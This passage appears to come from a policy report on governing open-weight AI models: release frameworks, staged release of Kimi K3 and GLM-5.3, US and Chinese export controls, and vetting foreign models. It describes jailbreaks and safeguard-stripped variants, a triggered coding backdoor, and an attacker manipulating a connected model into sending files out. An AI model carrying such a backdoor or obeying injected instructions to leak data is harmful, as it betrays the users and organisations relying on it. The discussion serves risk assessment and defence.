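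In the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues set out a procedure for making this choice. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Z.ai, where three of the eight authors work, develops the GLM models and publishes their weights. A company has an interest in rules that it can already meet, but the framework goes further than most developers do, with measures that include tests of deliberately altered copies and audits with full access to the weights.

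It asks a developer to consider four factors:

- The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what supervision. For published weights, this could be anything from a hospital to an unregulated personal project.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, including accidents. The framework distinguishes ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
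- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights, the developer should measure what a well-resourced group could get out of the model after altering it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through faster software repairs or screening of DNA orders.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount. There is no formula for combining the four factors, so the developer has to judge them together.

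The framework recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a closed model and an open one are equally good at finding flaws in hospital software, only the closed model's developer can block some of the people who try to misuse it. Ordinary users can also download a version of the open model whose refusals someone else has removed. The open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower test score.

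This reasoning seems right, but the framework doesn't put a number on the difference, so two developers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Resilience is also hard to apply, because a public download reaches well-defended and badly defended countries at once. A threshold that protected the least prepared countries would probably be much stricter than the one a Chinese or American developer would choose.

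The result of the assessment places the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for feedback.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer releases the model in stages, gives access to vetted researchers, or offers it as a hosted service while it decides about the weights.
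- In the red zone, the model crosses a "red line" for a danger such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or mass manipulation. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

The yellow zone is the hardest to use because its main controls, such as approving users and monitoring what they do, end when the weights are released. A yellow model therefore has to become green before then, either because the tests went better than expected or because defenders have caught up; otherwise, staging the release only postpones the risk.

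Tse and colleagues also match the amount of testing to a model's strength. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so hardly any would need the strictest treatment. This is in some tension with the argument for lower thresholds.

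A more useful rule is for developers to test a model again whenever they change its training, tools or form of release. For example, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from further training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4%, and says that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. A developer that relied on the old assessment would have badly underestimated that ability.

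### Who should set the thresholds

Özcan and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025). Most models would stay fully open. Models above a set danger threshold but still valuable to science would be available only to verified researchers or in sandboxes. A model that no one could release safely "must not be released at all". Transformer's 2026 article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes the same approach, with some future weights available only to verified users.

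The two schemes differ mainly in who decides. Tse and colleagues write for developers, who assess their own models. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and test methods, with formal international standards coming later. The developer would then have to show that its model met these requirements, for example with a safety case, which is a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence.

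Özcan and colleagues support this with a comparison from 2025. Anthropic decided that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give dangerous help with weapons, and added protections. DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions, and it did better than Opus 4 on general tests. The researchers acknowledge that these tests don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed weapons tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But nobody outside the companies could check, which is a good reason to want a common standard.

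Outside thresholds are clearly better than a developer's own for an authority that has to approve releases, but they are much harder to get. Özcan and colleagues found that the institutes had different priorities, with Britain's concentrating on frontier models and Singapore's on particular applications. A year later the British and American institutes did test Kimi K3 together, but they had no power to stop its release.

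### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot and Z.ai released their models a month apart in the summer of 2026.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 16 July | 14 August |
| Planned wait before publishing the weights | 11 days | About 14 days |
| Outside checks during the wait | British and American government institutes | Security partners chosen by Z.ai |
| Weights public | 27 July | By 6 September |

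*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule. Four days earlier, UK AISI and CAISI had reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

This looks reckless. The stronger reason to wait was K3's one complete attack on the simulated company network, because small organisations might not be able to cope with such a model. The finding about safeguards mattered less, since anyone with the weights could have removed better safeguards too. Moonshot could have made a reasonable case for publishing, as K3 was well behind the best American models, but four days left little time for anyone to discuss it. The UK AI Security Institute planned to run the same tests on K3 as on other open-weight models only after the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the decision.

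Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks for safety reasons, citing GLM-5.3's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened the controls. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, and the framework cites GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release. Even so, the delay was a real change. None of the technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined for popular open-weight models from 2025 mentioned staged release, including the one for Z.ai's own GLM-4.5.

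The delay was only about three days longer than Moonshot's ordinary gap between launch and weights, so what Z.ai did with the time matters more than its length. The company limited some exploit features to vetted partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as already available to subscribers, from $18 a month, while the weights were still to come. Z.ai could at least monitor and block those customers. It also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the wait, which was sensible only if Flash is much worse at hacking.

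The two-week delay was also short compared with the time defenders need. It lengthened their head start, about four months on the cautious estimate, by roughly an eighth. On 6 September, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replies that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests, because K3 produced no complete exploits in the government tests. K3's failure is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored well above K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench. Brockman's company competes with Z.ai, but later tests by others also found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits.

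### Limiting particular abilities

Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company said it had removed hacking-related material from the training text and practice tasks while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

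The restricted version therefore failed about twice as many tasks, 19% against 9.5%. It still did better than K3, so the public got a model more capable of hacking than the last one. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a weak promise if the frontier includes closed models, because Moonshot could then publish a model as capable as the best closed one, without the filters that closed models have around them. The method also has the known weaknesses of data filtering.

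DeepSeek may do something similar. At the Wuzhen conference in November 2026, its research engineer Gao Xi said that open release can amplify some security risks. DeepSeek is exploring a system that manages models by grade and places moderate limits on certain abilities of the open ones, according to Chen's *乌镇新声* (2026). Gao did not say which abilities or how the grades would be divided, so the plan is still a general direction and outsiders cannot yet check it.

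Chinese rules are moving the same way. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and they deal more with disclosure than with what a model can do. A developer could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model. They could have more effect if TC260 turned them into a standard that required models to pass tests before release.

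### What hosting platforms and licences can do

After release, hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope still control the easiest way to get a model. They can delete files, require people to identify themselves before downloading, and block accounts. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms as the natural place for such controls.

Deleting the original files of a famous model achieves little once copies are in circulation. Deleting altered versions does more good, because many would-be criminals depend on them. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000. These versions are hard to find because platforms host too many models to test each one thoroughly, and uploaders can leave out what they changed. People who upload altered versions also often fail to pass on the original model's use restrictions.

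Licences work only on people whom a developer can find and sue. That rules out most criminals but not the cloud companies that run the largest models for everyone else. The licences for K3 and GLM-5.3 already have special terms for such companies. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that the biggest hosts must pass a review whose scope and method Z.ai decides. K3's terms are commercial and, according to TechInformed, don't apply to companies that use the model only internally.

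Developers could use the same clauses to require hosts to run safety filters and check their customers. This would be worth doing, because a model as large as K3 is so expensive to run that many people who want to misuse it would have to rent access. It would not stop misuse of small models, which people can run on their own laptops.

### Watermarks and tracing

A watermark is a hidden pattern that shows where a text or a model came from. One well-known method for text secretly divides the vocabulary in half before the model picks each fragment, and nudges the model towards one half. In a passage of 200 fragments, chance would put about 100 in the favoured half. If someone who knows the divisions counts 130, the passage is almost certainly watermarked, since fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary passages of that length would reach that count.

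This works well on a hosted service. But with open weights, the nudge happens in the program that runs the model, so anyone running their own copy can switch it off. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues report that compressing, fine-tuning or merging models can make these watermarks undetectable. People compressed and fine-tuned GLM-5.3 within weeks of its launch.

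Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to tell whether one descends from the other. This helps a developer enforce its licence and a platform find copies of a model it has banned. The methods cannot yet properly handle models that combine several parents, and mapping a whole platform would take millions of comparisons.

Tracing does little to catch criminals. The investigator usually needs access to the suspect model, which a hacker keeps on a private machine. Even a perfect match identifies only the model, which hundreds of thousands of other people may also have downloaded. The main benefit of tracing is learning more about which models people misuse, which would improve the next estimate of added risk.

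### Updates, incident reports and warnings

Corrected weights help only the people who install them, and a criminal will keep the old version if it is more useful. Switching takes work even for honest users, because someone has to remake each of those 37 compressed copies of GLM-5.3, and a hospital that fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat its training and testing. A government that funds an adapted model should therefore budget for updates from the start.

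Incident reports help people learn from past attacks. Özcan and colleagues want national agencies to record cases such as AI-written exploit code in a common format, so that countries can compare them. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at indirect signs too. If customers of a hosted service start abusing it in a new way, people with private copies of a similar model are probably trying the same thing.

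Reports will always be incomplete because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Casper and colleagues identify a problem that is easier to fix: some major open-weight developers don't promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet about a serious flaw. Developers could easily remove this obstacle by making that promise.

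Warning defenders achieves the most, because repaired software resists attackers whichever model they use. Z.ai published a register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Axios reports that the company also offered to scan open-source code for maintainers. But maintainers still have to repair the flaws, which average nine per project in the register, and many open-source projects are run by volunteers in their spare time. A developer should therefore give maintainers the details well before it publishes the weights, and preferably help to write and test the repairs.

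This works for software because a repair can reach millions of machines in days. It would be far less effective against biological weapons, so if a model could give serious help with those, preventing harm would depend almost entirely on the decision made before release.

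## Complying with export controls on weights

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone transfers a listed technology abroad. Before releasing a model, a developer therefore has to check whether its government counts the release as an export. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has a licensing rule in force for the weights of large models. But the US government used its export powers against two closed models in June, and China has proposed licences for its largest models and already makes developers register some transfers.

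### What counts as an export

Exporting weights, unlike exporting a machine, leaves the original in place and creates a copy abroad, usually without a customs check. Officials therefore have to look at who will be able to use the technology, and where.

China's Commerce Ministry (2026) told reporters that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) applies this test to a single model in *技术出口目录修订*. A foreign customer who sends questions to a server in China gets only answers, so no technology has moved. A customer who receives the weights can run the model independently, so sending them is an export even if the Chinese company keeps all its intellectual property rights. A company that copies a model to its own data centre abroad also exports it, even though nobody else gains control.

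The table shows how China's draft would treat a model that it covers.

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under China's draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app or API | No licence |
| As a "lightweight" version on a phone or laptop | No licence |
| From the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Export; automatic licence available |
| As weights delivered privately | Export; ordinary licence |
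| From a new open-source release | Export; automatic licence available |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

American law is broader in one way, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But it generally exempts anything already published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Weights may not count as published if people have to apply to the developer for them.

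### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The United States first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that officials wanted to keep advanced models from people who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. Most of the rule concerned chips. A law firm's summary, Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), explains the new entry for weights, number 4E091:

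- It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It applied to models trained anywhere in the world on advanced chips subject to US controls. A Chinese company could have needed an American licence to give its own model to another company in China.
- Users in a limited number of allied countries were exempt. For everyone else, officials would start from a presumption of refusal.
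- Published weights were exempt.

Under the last exemption, a developer could publish its closed weights for the whole world without a licence, even though it would probably have been refused one to send the same weights to a single hospital in Kenya. Still, a government can hardly license each transfer of a file that anyone can download, and the strongest open-weight models of the time were trained with well under 10²⁶ operations.

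Industry disliked the rule mainly because of the chip limits. A trade group said it would break up supply chains and discourage the use of American technology, and NVIDIA complained it would control technology already found in gaming computers. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). Companies were due to start complying that month, so the entry for weights was never tested in practice.

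### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two models without writing a new general rule. On 12 June it notified Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would be subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on commercial exports, according to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026). The order told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026).

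Anthropic disagreed with the government's reasoning but complied by switching both models off. It presumably had little choice, because an online service cannot easily check each user's nationality.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the withdrawal in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on standards and releases for future models too.

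That last promise may affect Anthropic for longer than the order did, because it covers future models. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The Diffusion Rule controlled copies of the weights. The June order went further in one respect, by stopping people from using models that never left Anthropic's servers. China's draft expressly leaves that kind of access unrestricted.

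### The American position on an open release today

With the Diffusion Rule gone and the Anthropic order withdrawn, an American developer does not need an export licence to publish the weights of an ordinary commercial model, however large. The Commerce Department could still send a similar order to a developer preparing an open release. Nobody has tested in court whether the department could stop a company from publishing.

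Private transfers need more care because general American rules on embargoed countries, sanctioned organisations and military or weapons-related uses still apply to unpublished technology. A university that sends an unfinished model to a foreign partner should therefore check who will receive it and what they will use it for, and record both answers.

### What China proposes to license

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions in Announcement No. 48, including 23 in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

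The entry that matters most for open models covers the "core technology" of large models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (a parameter is a single weight)
- it is at a "global leading level", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's count of four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters as of October (Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8), none of which had reached 10²⁶ operations.

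Other entries depend on the training data, so they could cover much smaller models. Developers would not be allowed to export models that they had trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service, and they would need a licence to export models trained on "important data". Important data broadly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If officials classed electricity-grid records as important, a model with 8 billion weights trained on them might need a licence.

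There are exceptions for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain, and for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. The second exception applies only if the important data has not substantially improved research ability in its field, the developer takes security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a model covered by these exceptions can still need a licence because of its size.

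Accounts differ on how these tests fit together. The Straits Times describes the 2-trillion threshold as applying to models trained on important data. Two law firms treat size and data as separate tests, Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Beijing's Jincheng Tongda & Neal in its own article. The law firms' reading is stricter, so it is the safer one for a developer to plan around.

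The draft also restricts translation technology that exceeds set performance levels for Chinese and for China's minority languages. This could complicate a joint project on Mongolian or Kazakh, which are minority languages in China and national languages in neighboring countries.

### What China would exempt or approve automatically

The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or published research, so a foreign ministry that downloaded Kimi K3 in August could keep using it. The ministry would be sensible to save the download date and the public page in case someone later asks where its copy came from.

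New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licensing, and the Commerce Ministry says companies could basically export as soon as they report. According to Global Times, the same treatment would apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry also promises more help with exports for cooperation among WAICO members, but has not specified what kind. These exceptions are consistent with China's public promises of openness.

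The exemption for public technology covers only what the developer has published. Most Chinese models are released without their training code and intermediate checkpoints, so the exemption doesn't cover those. A foreign university could take the published weights freely, but sending it a private checkpoint to help with further training would probably be a new export by the Chinese developer. Joint research might qualify for an automatic licence, so before they start, partners should list the files each side will supply.

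### The registration duty already in force

The licences are only a proposal, but since 16 October exporters have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. This lasts until the final catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had begun but were not complete. They must register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license someone abroad to use it, for example by authorising use of the weights
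- let the technology's owner or controller in China become a foreign entity
- do anything else that the ministry specifies

The third case follows the dispute over Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta. Chinese authorities then forced the companies to undo the deal. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions, so a foreign partner that wants a share in a Chinese laboratory should get advice before signing.

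Registration is not a licence, and exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. On the form, they enter the recipient, the end use and the technology's secrecy grade. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that introduced a registration system alongside a draft, and thinks the ministry wants data to help it decide what to license.

Developers have kept publishing models. On 22 October a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open release and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, which makes registration sound more like a licence than it is. MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and upcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.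 DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of the top-ten condition or to be safe.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer test because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot offered the model through an API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also reports the release. Moonshot does not appear to have announced whether it registered. Either way, the new duty did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights within two weeks of the model's launch.

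### Since the consultation closed

The public could comment until 15 November, and China had not adopted a final catalogue by early December. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, described the final scope as undecided. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the changes as a proposal. The registration duty therefore remains in force, but the licensing duty has not begun.

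The text may still change. Two Beijing lawyers quoted in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* said the ministries had already revised some AI entries after companies objected to an earlier version.

### What a developer still cannot know

It is unclear how a public release fits the registration rules. Three of the four cases involve a foreign buyer, licensee or owner, but a developer that uploads weights to Hugging Face has no particular recipient. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. The reports about DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that companies register open releases. A cautious developer would register before uploading, because it cannot withdraw the weights if it later learns that registration was required.

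The meaning of "open source" matters even more, because most of the releases that the automatic licence seems intended to cover would not qualify under the strict Open Source AI Definition. Officials probably intend a looser meaning, but the final rules should state it.

The ministry offers automatic licensing for a company's "own cloud" abroad, but Chinese developers also sell their models through American providers such as Amazon Web Services. Amazon can download the weights itself if they are public, but otherwise the developer has to deliver a private copy, which looks like an ordinary export. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute expects compliance to delay or prevent some of these partnerships, and says it is unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

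Even if licences were granted quickly, requiring them would let the ministry decide whether to allow each open release, which it cannot do now. It could approve every release for two years, then start questioning those of the strongest models. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is leaving the supply open while making clear that it could close it.

### Why a cautious release can need more permission

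Export rules can discourage precautions that safety researchers recommend, such as sharing weights with vetted laboratories before publishing them. Suppose a Chinese developer finishes a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Under the draft, it could publish the weights with an automatic licence. If it first gave them privately to 20 vetted laboratories abroad, it would be making 20 ordinary exports, unless the work qualified as joint research. The Diffusion Rule had the same flaw.

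The developer can avoid this by giving the testers API access, which the draft exempts. But outside laboratories need the weights to run worst-case tests. The ministries could fix the problem by extending automatic licensing to safety tests by named institutions.

### Calculating whether a model crosses the line

A developer can estimate training compute from the rule of thumb introduced earlier:

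training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

The larger Qwen3.8 open-weight model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. Assume that Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

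6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.05 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about a fifth of 10²⁶, so the model is below the compute threshold, but it is above the parameter threshold and would need a licence. The token count is a guess, but it would have to be almost five times higher, about 175 trillion, for the model to reach the compute threshold. The compute figure also agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

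The two lines give such different results because many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model is used for each token. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, the same training would take about 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Chinese developers have a strong reason to use this design because they are short of chips. The parameter line therefore covers models that the compute line would not.

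### How developers could get around the thresholds

The table compares the Qwen model with three invented ones, all trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute | Line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Parameters |
| A slightly smaller version | 1.9 trillion | 95 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Neither |
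| One that uses all its parameters | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Compute |
| A smaller one of that kind | 400 billion | 400 billion | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | Neither |

The second model would probably be nearly as capable as the first, and ChinaTalk warns that laboratories could choose a size just under 2 trillion parameters for this reason. If the strongest models keep growing, however, staying below 2 trillion will mean giving up more capability. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and cutting one of those to 1.9 trillion would weaken it much more.

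Training compute is harder to disguise than model size, but it is also harder for outsiders to check because only the developer knows how many tokens it used. People also disagree in good faith about what to count. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.3's compute could mean the extra training alone or the total for both stages. A developer that trains on another model's outputs could leave out the compute that went into that model. Any rule that uses a compute threshold should specify what counts in these cases.

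The top-ten condition makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by choosing a convenient model size, but it is much less predictable. According to ChinaTalk, the draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency "or others", and names no ranking body. A cheap, fairly weak model could qualify because many people use it. A model could even need a licence because it ranked ninth for safety, which would penalise good safeguards. The ranking counts at the time of export, so a developer might finish a model without knowing whether releasing it will require a licence.

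Developers can also publish before the rules take effect, because public technology would be exempt. ChinaTalk sees this as an incentive to rush releases. K3.1 Pro does not appear to have been rushed, since its weights came out 12 days after launch, compared with 11 days for K3.

The Diffusion Rule covered models trained on American chips wherever the chips were, so a company could not avoid it by training abroad. China's draft may leave that option open, because its test is whether technology leaves China. A Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia might argue that the finished weights had never been in China, though it would probably still have exported the source code and methods behind them.

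### Whether the draft protects safety or industry

The ministry says that malicious actors could use some of these technologies to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. Several entries in the draft fit that explanation, including a ban on exporting certain technology for generating malicious code and a licence requirement for AI that finds software flaws above set levels. A government worried only about competition would have less reason to single out these technologies.

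The large-model entry fits it less well, because a model's size is a poor guide to how much it would help a criminal. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that caused the most concern about hacking in 2026, has fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Other entries might cover a similar model, but the two numerical thresholds would not. Making public releases easier than private transfers is also backwards from a safety point of view.

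There is strong evidence that industrial advantage matters too. The draft covers chip design, memory and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, none of which would help a lone attacker much. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a lead but not for preventing harm. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) describes the previous addition to the catalogue, battery manufacturing, as a sign that China believed it led the world in that field.

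Chinese state media are open about this motive. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) mentions national security and the protection of core technologies together, and analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) want to keep those technologies from leaving the country. Xi Jinping also linked the two aims in a 2020 speech, quoted by ChinaTalk, in which he said that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

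Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft could also be a response to Western demands for control over key technologies, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The American order against Anthropic four months earlier may have given Chinese officials more reason to respond, but they had been preparing the revision since the first half of the year.

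The draft's hacking entries mainly protect safety, while its large-model entry mainly protects Chinese companies' unpublished methods and gives the state a say over future releases. If the ministries also wanted the large-model entry to reduce misuse, they could add a test of what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards, and grant automatic licences only to models that pass.

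## Deciding whether to admit a foreign model

A ministry that is thinking of using Kimi K3 has to judge whether the model could harm its own systems, users or plans. The file is already public, so the ministry's choice, unlike Moonshot's decision to publish, makes almost no difference to what criminals can do. American officials have raised six worries about Chinese models: data going to China, hidden behaviour, political bias, weak safeguards, dependence, and theft from American companies. The evidence for these worries varies a lot, and running the model on the ministry's own machines almost entirely removes the worry about data going to China.

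### Data leaving the country

The complaint that DeepSeek sends users' data to China is mostly about the company's own app and website. The House Select Committee on China concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that the app does this. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave similar reasons when it banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies in 2026, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. The company's servers are in China, where the government can demand data from private firms, and the service collects personal details and tracks users.

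None of this applies when an organisation runs downloaded weights locally, because it controls the software and the network around them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, on its own cloud servers, without sending anything to Z.ai's service. Data can still leak if the organisation connects a model to email or the web and an attacker manipulates the model into sending files out. This can happen with an American model too. Blocking connections the task doesn't need prevents much of this leakage.

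### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for everyone except users who mention a certain defence company. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because if the trigger appears in one test prompt in a million, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of including it.

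The best evidence of something like this comes from the security company CrowdStrike. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This is worrying for anyone who uses the model to write software, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek did it on purpose. Training the model to avoid political topics could have damaged its coding by accident, and a saboteur would probably choose a trigger that researchers were less likely to try.

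The official evidence is weaker. DHS said that DeepSeek's models may contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in the company's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ in ways ordinary tests don't detect. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls this warning "a bit handwavy" because the same could be true of any AI system. The committees studied the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, but did not establish that it had led to a cyberattack or a leak, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

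DoorDash's precautions are a reasonable example for other organisations. It treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and accepts only file formats that it considers secure. It also checks each file's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that DoorDash has the file the developer published, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. That doubt may be reason enough to keep a model out of a system that controls a power station.

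### Political bias

CAISI has measured how often models' answers agree with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points. In its 2025 study, DeepSeek V3.1's answers did so 5% of the time in English and 12% of the time in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI later found a rate of about 26% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, 7% in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. The 26% is not comparable with DeepSeek's 12% because CAISI had changed the questions. K2 Thinking was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528 in Chinese and less censored in English, which contradicts Just Security's statement that CAISI has found the bias deepening with every new Chinese model and in every language.

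Running the model locally doesn't remove this bias, because it is in the weights. The bias hardly affects a tool that sorts invoices, but it could do damage in a school history tutor, particularly one that works in Chinese. It also extends to subjects other than China. Just Security mentions that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. Buyers should therefore test the model in their own languages and on disputes that involve their own countries.

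### Weak safeguards

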